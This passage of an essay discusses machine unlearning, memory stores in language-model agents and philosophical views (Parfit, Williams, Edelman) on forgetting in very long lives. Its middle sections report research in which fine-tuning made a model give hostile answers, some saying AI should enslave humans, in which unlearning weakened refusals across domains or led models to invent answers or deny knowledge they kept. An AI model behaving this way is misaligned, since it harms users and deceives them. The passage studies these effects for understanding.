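Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid this problem by copying states the other way, from the changed model into the original, which can still read them. If the changed model's states no longer carry a fact, the original's predictions get worse. They compare this drop with the one caused by states from a model that never learned the fact. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the model that never learned it.

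They applied the test to 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods. One method trains a model to answer "I don't know". In one such model, the average score was 0.025 for people's names, 0.038 for book titles and 0.049 for biographical details, so the model had learned to deny knowledge that was still almost entirely there. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions, perhaps because "I don't know" partly contradicts a plain "yes". Other methods scored higher. One of them teaches the model plausible alternative answers, and its best version scored 0.816, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models that had been taught the facts from models that hadn't. This suggests that unlearning can do more than hide information, although some methods do little more than that.

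Newer methods try to act at the layers where the answer forms. Kim and colleagues found that these layers differ from question to question, and that later layers mostly pass the answer on to the output. Their method estimates the right layer for each question and weakens the answer there. When the test removed 5 per cent of the facts from a model with 8 billion weights, this method made the model's answers much harder to tell from those of a model that had never learned the facts than any of the five methods they compared it with. The model also kept its other knowledge. But when the test removed 10 per cent of the facts from a smaller model, an older method produced more convincing forgetting, though it harmed the rest of the model more.

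Sometimes a method removes too much. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares methods that penalise a model for producing the unwanted text with methods that return its predictions for that text to what they were before it learned it. At the same level of forgetting, the restoring methods came about twice as close to a model that had never seen the text. The penalised models gave the text a far lower probability than a model new to it would, so they had learned to avoid the text rather than returned to not knowing it. Someone who had *Hamlet* removed this way, hoping to see it fresh, might instead find its plot implausible. The restoring methods rely on a copy of the model from before it learned the text, and nobody has such a copy of a brain.

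Even perfectly subtracting what a network learned from the deleted data would not always produce the network that would have existed without that data. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove this for a simple network that can use two clues to predict an answer. The first clue is easy and works on all the data. The second works on most of the data but strongly suggests the wrong answer in one small group, so it is useless over the whole set and the network never learns it. A network trained without the small group comes to rely mainly on the second clue. To match that network, an unlearning method would have to teach the original network to use the second clue. Two common methods never match it in this example, and a third can take almost as long as retraining from scratch.

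Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight methods for making an image classifier forget a fifth of its training pictures. They reused each resulting network to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The network retrained without the pictures got 90.3 per cent right, while the unlearned networks got between 75.5 and 89.7 per cent. The best unlearned network's features differed from the retrained network's about as much as the original network's did, so its method may have done well by changing the original very little.

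The forgetting proposal sets a different standard, since it is meant to keep what experiences have taught. Suppose our playgoer ignores theatre reviews because a critic she read for years praised every play she hated. If she had never read him, she might have learned to trust reviews. Deleting her memories of his columns would not give her that trust, and the proposal does not require it to. She would still ignore reviews, though she might no longer know why.

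## Memory stores and character in language models

A memory is much easier to remove if it was never in a network's weights. Many language models now work as *agents*, where a program lets the model carry out tasks over many steps, such as answering a shop's customers. The program usually keeps records of past interactions in a *memory store* outside the model. Anyone with access to the store can delete a record as easily as a file, without changing the weights. An agent of this kind can therefore lose all its records of the past without losing its English, general knowledge or manners.

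### An agent with fixed weights

When a customer's message arrives, a typical agent goes through four steps:

1. The program searches the store for records that seem relevant, such as the customer's earlier complaints.
2. It gives the model these records together with the new message and the shop's instructions.
3. The model calculates a reply or an action, such as sending a refund.
4. The program adds a record of what happened to the store.

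Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this as a pair of equations. Slightly simplified, they are

action = *f*(*θ*, *x*, *R*(*M*, *x*))

new *M* = *U*(*M*, *x*, action, result)

where *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for the message, *M* for the store, *R* for the search and *U* for the update. There is no equation for a new *θ*, because the weights never change. If somebody empties *M*, the agent will treat tomorrow's first message just as it would have done on its first day, apart from any randomness in how it chooses words.

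Engineers can carry out all three kinds of forgetting on such an agent. Emptying the store is a full wipe, and deleting one customer's records is selective removal. Du also mentions stores that discard records older than a set number of days. This is close to Belshaw's moving envelope, except that each record stays clear until it is deleted. Du describes such rules as predictable but says they don't take context into account, so they discard important warnings as readily as small talk.

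This only weakly supports the forgetting proposal. K.C.'s case was informative because nobody had designed his brain to keep facts apart from events, whereas engineers deliberately put the agent's records outside its weights. A drawback of this separation is that the agent learns nothing when it acts. Our playgoer would keep the lesson of the twelfth dinner after forgetting the dinner, but an agent whose record of a conversation is deleted that evening loses both the conversation and anything it might have learned from it.

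### Human labels for an agent's records

Researchers have borrowed psychologists' terms for these stores. Du's example of episodic memory is a set of records in which a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The conclusion that this user wants the day written before the month is semantic memory. Procedural memory consists of reusable skills. For example, Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game *Minecraft*, saved small programs after checking that they worked. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms and adds sensory and working memory for information that an agent holds only briefly.

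The labels are a convenient way to say what a record is for. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) use them only as vocabulary and warn that they are not evidence that language models remember as people do. "Episodic" is probably the most misleading label. A log entry is more like a page in a diary than a recollection, and a man with K.C.'s amnesia could read his own diary without remembering the events in it. It is unsettled whether such systems have any experiences to renew.

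Calling part of an agent's memory store "semantic memory" is misleading, because that part holds only what the agent has learned while working. Most of the agent's general knowledge is in its weights, so emptying that part of the store would not cause anything like semantic dementia.

The term "procedural memory" covers very different things. An agent's saved skill is often a page of instructions that the model has to read every time it does the task. That is closer to the explanations D.A. needed each day before he could use his unfamiliar tools than to a practised skill. Huang and colleagues also count skills trained into the weights as procedural memory, although deleting a file removes written instructions but not a trained skill.

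Researchers disagree about the borders too. In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) call the division into three kinds a useful idealization and treat workflows extracted from past interactions as boundary cases. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) hold that a pattern found in old records stops being memory once the system turns it into reusable guidance. When clearing an agent's memory, an engineer who follows Zhou and colleagues would keep the guidance, while one who follows Huang and colleagues might delete it along with the logs.

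### From one complaint to a general rule

Du uses the example of an agent that handles returned goods to explain how the kinds of memory fit together, and we can extend it. A customer writes that a lamp arrived four days ago with a cracked base, and mentions that she is moving house on Friday. The agent sends a replacement by express delivery, and it arrives before she moves. The table shows how the agent makes increasingly general use of this episode.

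| Stage | What the agent has | What is left if somebody deletes the log |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A dated record of the lamp, the move and the replacement | Nothing |
| General rule | A note in the store that goods damaged within seven days qualify for express replacement | The note |
| Written procedure | A script for checking the date and ordering the replacement | The script |
| Trained skill | Weights that make the model follow the procedure without reading it | The skill, and perhaps details of the episode |

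Agents do not reliably derive general rules from their logs. Du writes that this usually depends on rules written by developers or on a model periodically summarising the records, and that both are fragile. He imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and repeatedly summarises its history. After a week, the 350 interactions have been through at least three rounds of summary, and an instruction given once on the first day, never to call a certain database directly, may well have disappeared. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that agents can often benefit from individual past episodes but do not reliably turn them into stable general rules. Deleting an agent's logs and keeping its rules may therefore remove much knowledge that is missing from the rules, as well as the record of events.

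The logs are also the evidence for the rules. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose notes are linked to the observations behind them, so that it can reconsider its conclusions. If the shop's agent worked out its seven-day rule from complaints made in December, when the shop was unusually generous, it could use the logs to notice this in March and correct the rule. Without the logs, it could not tell how far the rule depended on that unusual month, just as the playgoer who has forgotten her dinners cannot tell how far one bad year explains her friend's temper.

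As long as everything is in the store, deleting the log removes the episode unless someone overlooks a copy. For example, a summary might still mention a customer who was moving on Friday. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that nothing in a typical agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in material derived from it. They examined 435 works on such agents and found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to discarding it. But anything left over can be found simply by searching text.

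### Training experience back into the weights

Deleting the log is no longer enough to make the model forget once engineers have trained it on the log's contents. In 2026, several teams built agents that learn this way. They often use an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed.

In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) had an agent train an adapter during long conversations. When the text grew too long, the agent wrote questions and answers about it, trained the adapter on them, and cleared the text. The researchers then tested the agent with 500 questions about long chat histories, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched those of the correct answer. A model with 8 billion weights averaged 3.5 with no memory, 29.0 with a searchable store, 31.7 with written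 summaries, and 41.9 with the adapter.

If the complaint about the lamp had been one of these conversations, the adapter might have retained the date of the customer's move after the text was gone. This was more likely because the agent was instructed to produce questions about people, times, plans and events. Its recall was patchy, though, with only a quarter of its answers matching exactly. A smaller model scored 41.2 after training on questions and answers but only 10.4 after training on the raw text of the conversations.

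Training on lessons alone comes closer to the aim of the forgetting proposal. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *ReTTT* (2026) on 140 household tasks in a simulated home. Every five steps, the agent reviewed what had happened and wrote lessons, for example that an object put in the refrigerator does not count as cooled until the agent takes a further action. A program discarded any lesson that contradicted the record and trained an adapter on the rest.

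The untrained agent completed 47 per cent of the tasks. It completed 54 per cent when it could read its lessons as text, and 64 per cent when they were trained into the adapter. An agent trained on the raw record of its actions completed 51 per cent, so training on the lessons helped more than training on the events they came from. These success rates do not show whether somebody could still extract details of the failed attempts from the adapter. The researchers also reset the adapter after every task, so the lessons did not last. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) describes a more durable version, in which a model summarises its successes and failures as lessons and strategies and then trains on guidance based on them, so that they become part of the model.

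Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, asked when an agent has learned enough from its records to do without them. Their system trains an adapter on records of past tasks, then compares the trained model without the records to the original model with access to them. It removes the records for a skill from the searchable store only if the trained model does at least about as well as the original and passes a minimum standard.

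They tried this on questions that require combining facts from several articles. The store held 600 records covering five skills, and three of those skills passed the test. Removing the 331 records for those three skills hardly changed performance on new questions. The agent scored 70.9 on the same kind of 100-point scale, compared with 71.1 when it kept everything. Removing 331 records at random lowered the score to 67.6, and removing all but 13 straight after training lowered it to 66.8. The agent no longer needed the records for some skills but still needed them for others, and completing the training was not enough to tell which.

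Keeping the records was still useful on the whole. On a set of household tasks, the success rate was 85 per cent for the trained agent without records, 82 per cent for the untrained agent with records, and 90 per cent for an agent with both training and records.

Yang and colleagues archived the 331 records rather than destroying them. They caution that removing records from the store does not erase what the weights have learned from them. Han and colleagues make the same contrast more generally, rating external stores as the best kind of memory for tracking deletions and weights as the worst.

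An agent that has learned from its logs may restore a deleted record, which *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls *backflow*. Suppose somebody deletes the customer's moving date from the store, but the model has learned it and mentions it in a later conversation. The program then saves that conversation as a new record. To remove the date for good, an engineer has to remove it from the store and the weights together, and removing it from the weights involves the same difficulties as any other unlearning.

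Unlearning can also lead a model to invent answers. In an experiment in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), a model had learned facts about a person that were in neither the agent's store nor the files it could search. Whichever of three common unlearning methods researchers used, the model then made up an answer when it might have declined to give one. An agent that invents a moving date is less useful than one that asks for it. Unlearning had arguably made the model's conduct less honest, as well as removing the facts.

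### Where an agent's character sits

An agent can be honest, patient or eager to flatter in the sense that it tends to behave that way across many situations. It has a character in this limited sense whether or not anything matters to it.

Part of this character comes from text. The shop's agent may be patient because it was trained to be, because the shop's instructions require it, or because a note in its memory store records that short replies led to complaints. Clearing the memory store would remove only the note.

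The contents of a memory store can greatly affect how an agent behaves. Du describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers simulated a town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model with a store of observations. When the researchers removed the component that drew general conclusions from these observations, the characters stopped making coherent plans over several days and fell into repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored preference can silently determine an agent's default behaviour, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it is easier to retrieve. These effects concern competence and habit more than values, but the difference would be hard to tell from the agent's behaviour alone. Keeping the conclusions an agent has drawn from its logs would probably help it stay recognisable after the logs are cleared.

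The rest of an agent's character is in the weights, where training on a narrow task can change behaviour well beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code without telling the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions.

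*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also describes a comparison in which the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security course. Training on these examples produced hardly any misconduct elsewhere, so the code alone does not explain the effect. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about what sort of author would write them. Somebody who secretly gives people dangerous code is more likely to be malicious in other ways than somebody who writes it for a class.

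*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives this explanation some support in a model with 14 billion weights. Harmful training in four unrelated subjects involved a small set of directions in the model's internal signals that existed before the training. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the untrained model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. The training apparently brought out a malicious character that the model already had the makings of.

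Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, measured such traits separately. They had a model answer questions while showing a trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up, and then while avoiding it. They averaged the internal signals in each case and subtracted one average from the other:

trait direction = average signal with the trait − average signal without it

They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on various sets of examples. The more the training shifted a model's signals along one of these directions, the more the model showed the corresponding trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Some of the training examples had no faults other than mistakes in a particular subject.

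If a single direction affects how a model behaves on many topics, removing something narrow from the weights might also change its character. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this can happen. The researchers made models unlearn their trained refusals of dangerous requests on one subject, such as cybersecurity, and then checked seven areas, including bias, privacy, and medical and legal questions. Refusals sometimes weakened in unrelated areas too. Areas that the model represented similarly in its early layers were more likely to be affected together. Adding a few examples from the affected areas to the training largely prevented the damage.

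This experiment gives anyone who edits weights reason for caution, but it bears only indirectly on forgetting events. Refusing is a form of conduct, so removing a refusal is more like weakening a scruple than erasing the memory of an evening at the theatre. If deleting the memory of the complaint about the lamp made the agent less honest with other customers, that would be a much more serious problem for the forgetting proposal.

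Training can improve a model's character too, though with mixed success. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, experimented on older versions of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training also helped when it used stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases much like the test raised the model's score but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. So the models seem to have learned more from reasons and from examples unlike the test than from practising the right answers.

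Character training may carry over to new situations less often than these results might suggest. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Bad character spreads easily from a few thousand examples of code, while good character often fails to spread. Part of the explanation may be that the two have to meet different standards. A model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time has plainly gone wrong, but a model that is honest four times out of five has not become honest. The same amount of spreading could therefore count as a striking result for bad character and a failure for good character.

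The most encouraging of these findings for premise 3 is that stories can shape a model's conduct in situations the stories don't cover. The model does not need the stories in its prompt, just as a woman might stay honest without thinking of her father's lie. But the training that produced the good conduct may also have left traces of the stories in the model's weights. A better test would remove those traces and see whether the good conduct lasted. Until someone does this, the patients with amnesia remain better evidence that values can outlast the memories that produced them.

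### Restoring an earlier copy

Engineers can also make a model forget by restoring a saved copy of its earlier weights. Suppose the shop trains its agent on the logs at the end of every month. In July, the customer asks the shop to remove her February complaint about the lamp. If the shop restores the copy from the end of January, her complaint will certainly be gone from the weights. But the agent will also lose everything else it learned from February to June, which might include the returns policy the shop introduced in April and a gentler way of dealing with angry customers that the agent learned in May.

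Subtracting only February's change would not solve the problem, because later changes built on it. The way our playgoer came to expect her friend to be late shows why. Suppose her expectation *p* starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 1 each time he is late. After the first late evening *p* is 0.5, and after the second it is 0.75, so the second evening added 0.25. Subtracting the first evening's 0.5 leaves 0.25. But if the first evening had never happened, the second would have raised *p* from 0 to 0.5. She learned less from the second evening because she had already learned something from the first.

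The shop could get the right result by retraining January's copy on every later conversation except the customer's, but only if it still has the other logs. Ren and colleagues built an agent that clears its records as soon as it has learned from them, which rules out the most reliable way of removing a single record later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in current systems, where information mostly flows one way, from records into weights, and engineers cannot easily edit or undo the resulting changes to the weights.

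Separate adapters would limit the loss. *PEAM* (2026) describes a *Minecraft* agent that trains a different adapter for each category of experience, so that learning in one category interferes less with the others. If the shop's agent had one adapter for returns and another for dealing with angry people, the shop could restore the returns adapter from January and keep the agent's gentler manner. This would work only if the complaint had affected the returns adapter alone, but an angry customer returning a lamp might have affected both.

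Returning a person to an earlier copy would reverse Belshaw's moving envelope, because she would keep her oldest memories and lose the recent ones. If Elina Makropulos at 342 were returned to the state her brain was in at 42, three centuries of plays, cities and people would be new to her again. She could be surprised by endings and learn her later roles afresh, which she could not do if she lost only her memories of events. But she would also lose everything she had learned since, so premise 2 would fail. She would keep all her values if her character had stayed fixed for all that time, as Greene's version of the proposal allows. But if she had become kinder at 200, she would lose that change and might not make it again.

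## Whether a person has reason to want a future without these memories

Someone could be convinced that forgetting would cure her boredom and leave her character intact, and still not want the life it offered. Williams thought such a life must be "adequately related" to the aims that now make her want to survive. As Belshaw notes, Williams admitted that this was vague, but he did require the future to offer some hope for her categorical desires, which give her a reason to go on living.

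This condition is separate from whether she will still exist. Greene points out that Williams thought a lack of connection with her present aims was reason enough to reject a future, whichever theory of personal identity is right.

### Four aims and three ways of forgetting

Suppose our playgoer is sixty and has four reasons for wanting to live on. She wants to finish a history of her local theatre, which will take another fifteen years. She wants to stay married to her husband, and she wants to go on seeing good plays. She also wants never to forget her brother, who died when she was twenty.

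If a wipe removed all her memories of events tonight, it would serve two of her aims. She could still finish the book, because she would know what she was writing and what she had found out, and she would enjoy the plays more. This is better than the case Williams rejected, in which the later person has lost her present concerns as well as her memories. But the wipe would damage her third aim, because she would know that she was married without remembering a single day of the marriage. It would defeat her fourth, because she would know her brother only by name and through some facts about him.

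Belshaw imagines a more drastic choice, between thirty more years of one's present life and an endless, good human life with no psychological connection to it. He thinks very few people would choose the endless one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges that confidence in a blog post, *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014). He quotes a scene in which a man describes ornamental fish whose memory lasts thirty seconds, so that one greets a fish it has known for a hundred years as a stranger. Schwitzgebel expects readers to protest that this is not what they meant by immortality, and asks whether they are sure. His question is also awkward for defenders of gradual fading, because someone in Belshaw's moving envelope eventually forgets as much as the fish does, though much more slowly.

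Gradual fading lets the playgoer achieve most of her aims. She will remember writing the book when she finishes it, and she will always remember about fifty years of her marriage. But her brother died forty years ago, so her memories of him are already faint. Within ten years she will remember nothing about him, so fading defeats her aim of remembering him as surely as a full wipe would.

Selective removal could leave her memories of her brother intact. In principle it meets Williams's condition best, because she could keep every memory that her aims depend on and delete only those of the evenings at the theatre. In practice, her aims depend on some of those memories too, because her husband sat next to her on many of those evenings and her book draws on what she saw there.

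All this concerns the next few decades. By the time she is 560, she will have finished or lost nearly everything she wanted at 60, whichever way she forgets. To judge whether she has reason to want that distant life, we need a way to measure how closely it is connected to her present one.

### Connections and chains

In *Personal Identity* (1971), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters when a person survives is not strictly identity. He used a case from David Wiggins, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Some people have survived with half their brain destroyed, so the man would presumably have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It would be strange to say that he dies because both transplants succeed. Yet the two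 resulting people could live at opposite ends of the earth, so they are different people, and he cannot be identical to both. Parfit concluded that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it is not identity.

If that is right, we can stop asking whether the woman of 560 would be the same person and ask how much of what matters would remain. Parfit distinguished two relations:

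- *Connectedness* consists of direct links. One example is the link between an experience and a later memory of it. Others are the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, and the link between different expressions of a lasting trait.
- *Continuity* requires only overlapping chains of direct links. A woman who remembers nothing of a day long ago still has continuity of memory with it if, on every day since, she remembered the day before.

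Connectedness comes in degrees and weakens over time. Continuity can run unbroken through any number of years.

Parfit described creatures much like the people in Belshaw's envelope, with everlasting bodies but direct psychological links that hold only over limited periods. He thought they had one reason to call themselves immortal, since the whole of each life is continuous, and one reason not to. If such a creature said "I spent a period in Paris", her listeners could not assume that she remembered it, that her character had been similar then, or that she was still carrying out any plan she had made there. Parfit suggested that she use "I" for the times most closely connected to the present, "past selves" for more distant times, and "ancestral self" where no direct links remain.

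### How quickly the links run out

Suppose that, of the events a woman can remember at any time, she can still remember 80 per cent ten years later. The figure is invented, but it shows how the two relations come apart. After *n* decades, the share she can still remember is

share = 0.8ⁿ

If a person loses a fifth of her remaining memories each decade, she will keep about 11 per cent of today's memories after a century and about 0.001 per cent after five centuries. If she can recall 10,000 events today, she will recall about 1,070 of them in a hundred years. In five hundred years, there is only about a 13 per cent chance that she will recall any of them. Yet each decade of her life stays closely linked to the next, because she keeps four-fifths of her memories over that time.

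People also lose many memories in ordinary life. At the same rate, a woman of eighty would remember a third of the events she could remember at thirty. Yet few people would say that a woman of thirty has no reason to save for her old age.

The calculation treats all memories alike, but people may keep the ones that matter most to them, as Gorman warned. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 matter this much, and 99 per cent of those survive each decade. After five centuries she would still have about 60 of them. She might then remember her brother, but she would probably also remember the best *Hamlet* she ever saw, and the forgetting was meant to prevent that.

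### Counting values and traits

Memory is only one of Parfit's direct links. If lasting traits count too, the result depends heavily on whether her character changes. The table gives memory and character equal weight, which is arbitrary because nobody knows how to count traits or weigh them against memories. The middle column shows the result if her character stays fixed, as Greene allows. The last column shows the result if 5 per cent of it changes each decade, which is closer to Belshaw's view.

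| Time ahead | Memories of events alone | Memories and a fixed character | Memories and a slowly changing character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| 100 years | 11% | 55% | 35% |
| 500 years | 0.001% | 50% | 4% |

If a person's character stays fixed, her connectedness to her future self never falls below the weight given to character, but if her character slowly changes, that connectedness eventually disappears. Anyone who thinks connectedness gives a person her reason to want a future should therefore prefer Greene's version to Belshaw's, provided that a character could stay fixed through centuries of renewed experience. The dementia survey by Strohminger and Nichols offers some support for giving character more than half the weight, since relatives cared far more about moral traits than about memory when they judged whether a patient was still the same person.

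But traits are also less personal than memories. Thousands of people are honest and love the theatre. On Parfit's account, a stranger who shares those traits has no connection with the playgoer, because a trait connects her to a later person only if it continues from her into that person. Some readers will find that continuity enough, but others will feel that a woman with her tastes and no memory of her past is only a little closer to her than the stranger is.

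Parfit suspected that connectedness matters more than continuity. He thought this was clearly true of imaginary creatures that reproduce by dividing, each of whom is as distant from a remote descendant as a man is from his great-great-grandson. He admitted that the same claim about our own survival would need more arguments than he had space to give. He also doubted that change was much like death. If a man who hates red hair and votes Labour fused with one who loves red hair and votes Conservative, the resulting person would be indifferent to red hair and could vote either way. He thought only very self-satisfied people would regard such changes as death.

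### Greene's reply about identity

Greene argues that gradual fading is compatible with most theories of what makes somebody the same person over time. Theories based on the body place no limit on how much a person can forget. Theories based on memory usually allow indirect links, because requiring direct ones gives inconsistent results. A woman of 200 might remember being 150 but not being 100, though at 150 she remembered being 100. If direct memory were required, she would be the same person at 200 as at 150, and at 150 as at 100, but not at 200 as at 100. Allowing indirect links solves this, and fading memory preserves an indirect link back to the beginning of her life.

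Someone can keep the requirement of direct memory by giving up the assumption that a very long life belongs to only one person. As Greene describes it, the philosopher David Lewis thought that a life like that of Methuselah, the biblical figure who lived for 969 years, might contain many overlapping people, each made up of suitably related stages. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* objects that this view allows a single body to contain more than one person at the same time. Lewis tried to soften this by counting people according to their present stages, which overlapping people share, but the article argues that this does not save the view and leads to further absurdities.

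Greene concedes that if survival strictly required direct memory, a person whose memories gradually faded would eventually cease to exist. But he notes that Lewis and others who require direct connections also count connections other than memory. She could meet their requirement if her character stayed the same.

This is a good answer to the worry that the forgetful person would die without noticing. It helps less with Williams's condition, which a future can fail even if the same person survives to live it.

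### Edelman's trilemma

The psychologist Shimon Edelman (2018), in *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*, argues that nobody can have all three things in his title. He had spent a day walking through a canyon in Utah, wishing it would never end, when he realised that he could walk the same loop again the next day. He wondered whether he could go on feeling the thrill of novelty forever. His argument has six premises:

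1. Thinking ahead gives a creature an evolutionary advantage.
2. In complex surroundings, seeking novelty makes it better at thinking ahead.
3. Happiness evolved to regulate behaviour, including exploration.
4. Happiness does this only if it comes and goes, because a reward that is always available loses its value.
5. Any memory has a finite capacity.
6. A person's accumulated experience makes up part of her identity.

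From the first four premises, Edelman infers that creatures like us need new experiences to be happy, since reliving old ones soon loses its appeal. The fifth premise implies that someone who keeps having new experiences for long enough must lose her memories of some old ones, and the sixth implies that this loss disrupts her identity. So she can have at most two of the following: an identity built from all her accumulated memories, recurring joy in novelty, and a life many times the normal length.

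A bigger memory would not help. Following Parfit, Edelman thinks that endlessly accumulating experiences would eventually change the person so much that someone else would be enjoying the canyon.

Defenders of forgetting can accept the first five premises, and even the sixth, which says only that experience makes up *part* of identity. They reject the stronger claim, which the conclusion needs, that a person must keep all her experiences to keep the identity worth having. Edelman defines that identity as the sum of a lifetime's experiences and expressly excludes "a sliding window" of recent ones. Belshaw's moving envelope is such a window, so Edelman's definition rules it out before the argument begins. In Edelman's terms, Belshaw gives up the first of the three things and keeps the other two.

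Edelman concedes that his argument is moot if we settle for a fluid and changeable identity. He also says that an identity can count as intact despite normal forgetting, which he contrasts with the forced deletion of memories that are central to a person's emotional life. This helps defenders of gradual fading, perhaps more than he intended. If normal forgetting leaves identity intact over eighty years, he needs to explain why it would not do so over eight hundred. The obvious explanation is that far more would be gone by then, but that makes the amount lost matter as well as whether the loss was forced.

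It is also unclear whether keeping every memory would keep a person the same. Edelman mentions a study in which 20 people who remember an extraordinary amount of their own lives all scored above a comparison group on openness to absorbing and "self-altering" experiences. He suggests that cultivating an exceptional memory might make someone's personality change faster. A questionnaire about openness is weak evidence of actual change, but it doesn't support the idea that perfect memory would keep a person's character from changing.

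Edelman's more personal objection is harder to dismiss. He doubts that he could honestly claim to have been happy if he soon forgot an experience entirely, or had to discard the memory to make room for another. For someone who feels this way, remembering a happy day is part of what makes it worth having. If her memory of the day faded gradually, she could look back on it for decades and keep some of that value, which she would lose if the memory were deleted the next morning.

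### Gorman's two pills

Gorman tests our attitude to very long lives with the memory pill, which would let a jaded patient enjoy old pleasures again. If the idea of taking it bothers us, we should worry that a very long life spent repeating forgotten pursuits would seem futile in the same way. Someone who takes up chess for the second time, knowing that she once got all she could from it, may be unable to care about it.

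People differ over whether they would want to repeat experiences they had forgotten. Gorman observes that some readers return to *Harry Potter* whenever it begins to fade from memory, while others see no point. But it is hard to predict from a taste for rereading how someone would feel if she had nothing else to do for eternity. Belshaw replies that people already know others have done the same things countless times, and this does not usually spoil those things for them. This reply works better for enjoyment than for achievement. Knowing that millions have read *Hamlet* does not make reading it pointless, but a woman who solves a problem and then learns that she solved it two centuries ago may well feel that she has wasted her time.

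The stronger pill would prevent the feeling of futility, because the patient would no longer know that she had ever played chess or erased anything. Gorman objects that this would break her psychological continuity so much that the person who survives might not be her.

By Parfit's definitions, the stronger pill would not break continuity, because the patient would wake with her other memories, her intentions and her traits. It would reduce connectedness, perhaps only slightly if she lost nothing but chess. But Gorman's patient cannot enjoy anything, so she might have to erase a great deal. She would also lose her memories of whatever had absorbed her most, which are likely to be most closely tied to her aims.

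The stronger pill also goes beyond the forgetting proposal, which lets people keep factual knowledge about themselves. Defenders of the proposal therefore do not have to justify the break the pill causes, but they cannot use the pill to remove the futility either. Greene's reply has the same limit. If memories fade gradually, neighbouring stages of a life can be perfectly connected by memory, so there is no sudden break, but the person still knows that she has done it all before.

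### Wanting a future that leaves you cold

Belshaw rejects Williams's condition outright. He imagines Max, who wants to be alive in thirty years and expects to have desires then about the following thirty, and so on without end. Max has no plans for the distant future and accepts that the projects he will have by then don't interest him now. Belshaw thinks Max still has reason to take the elixir, and that as long as his character changes gradually, it will be Max who wants those later years.

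According to Big Questions Online, Williams argued that nobody has good reason to care about a self six thousand years away in the special way people care about themselves. Max's reasoning does not clearly refute this. It forms a chain, like Parfit's continuity. Max today has reason to want the next thirty years, and in thirty years will have reason to want the thirty after that. It does not follow that Max today has an equally strong reason to want the last thirty years in the chain. A woman may love her daughter, who will love her own daughter, without caring equally about a descendant ten generations on.

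Max might answer that he already has an aim that covers his whole future, which is to go on having things to care about, whatever they turn out to be. In that case he satisfies Williams's condition instead of refuting it. Williams would probably have thought this aim too little to give him a reason to go on. Belshaw reports that Williams asked whether a bare desire to stay alive could give someone such a reason, and answered that "perhaps" it could not. But Max wants more than to stay alive. He wants a life full of interests, and that desire does not seem empty even though he leaves the details open. Many young people want something similar when they think about being old.

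How far into the future Max needs a reason to live also depends on what he is choosing. Elina Makropulos had to keep taking her elixir, so each time she only needed a reason to want the years until the next dose. Someone with Max's outlook would have such a reason every time, and could live for thousands of years without ever needing a reason to care about that whole span. But if a single dose made him live forever, with no way out, he would be committing a person in the distant future to a life based on desires that person might not share.

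### Promises and friends

Suppose our playgoer promises her husband that she will never sell their house, and two hundred years later neither of them remembers her saying it. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) considers whether weak psychological connections can cancel a promise. He thinks that if identity over time just consists of bodily and psychological continuity, it becomes more plausible that a later self is not bound by an earlier self's promise, though this does not strictly follow.

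Someone who receives a promise can guard against this by asking for the words "I shall help you, and all your later selves". There is no equally good safeguard on the promiser's side, because if the playgoer promises on behalf of all her later selves, one of them might reasonably reply that the earlier self could bind only herself.

Parfit's main example is a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will do this automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to consent. She may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, and that the middle-aged man cannot release her from her promise.

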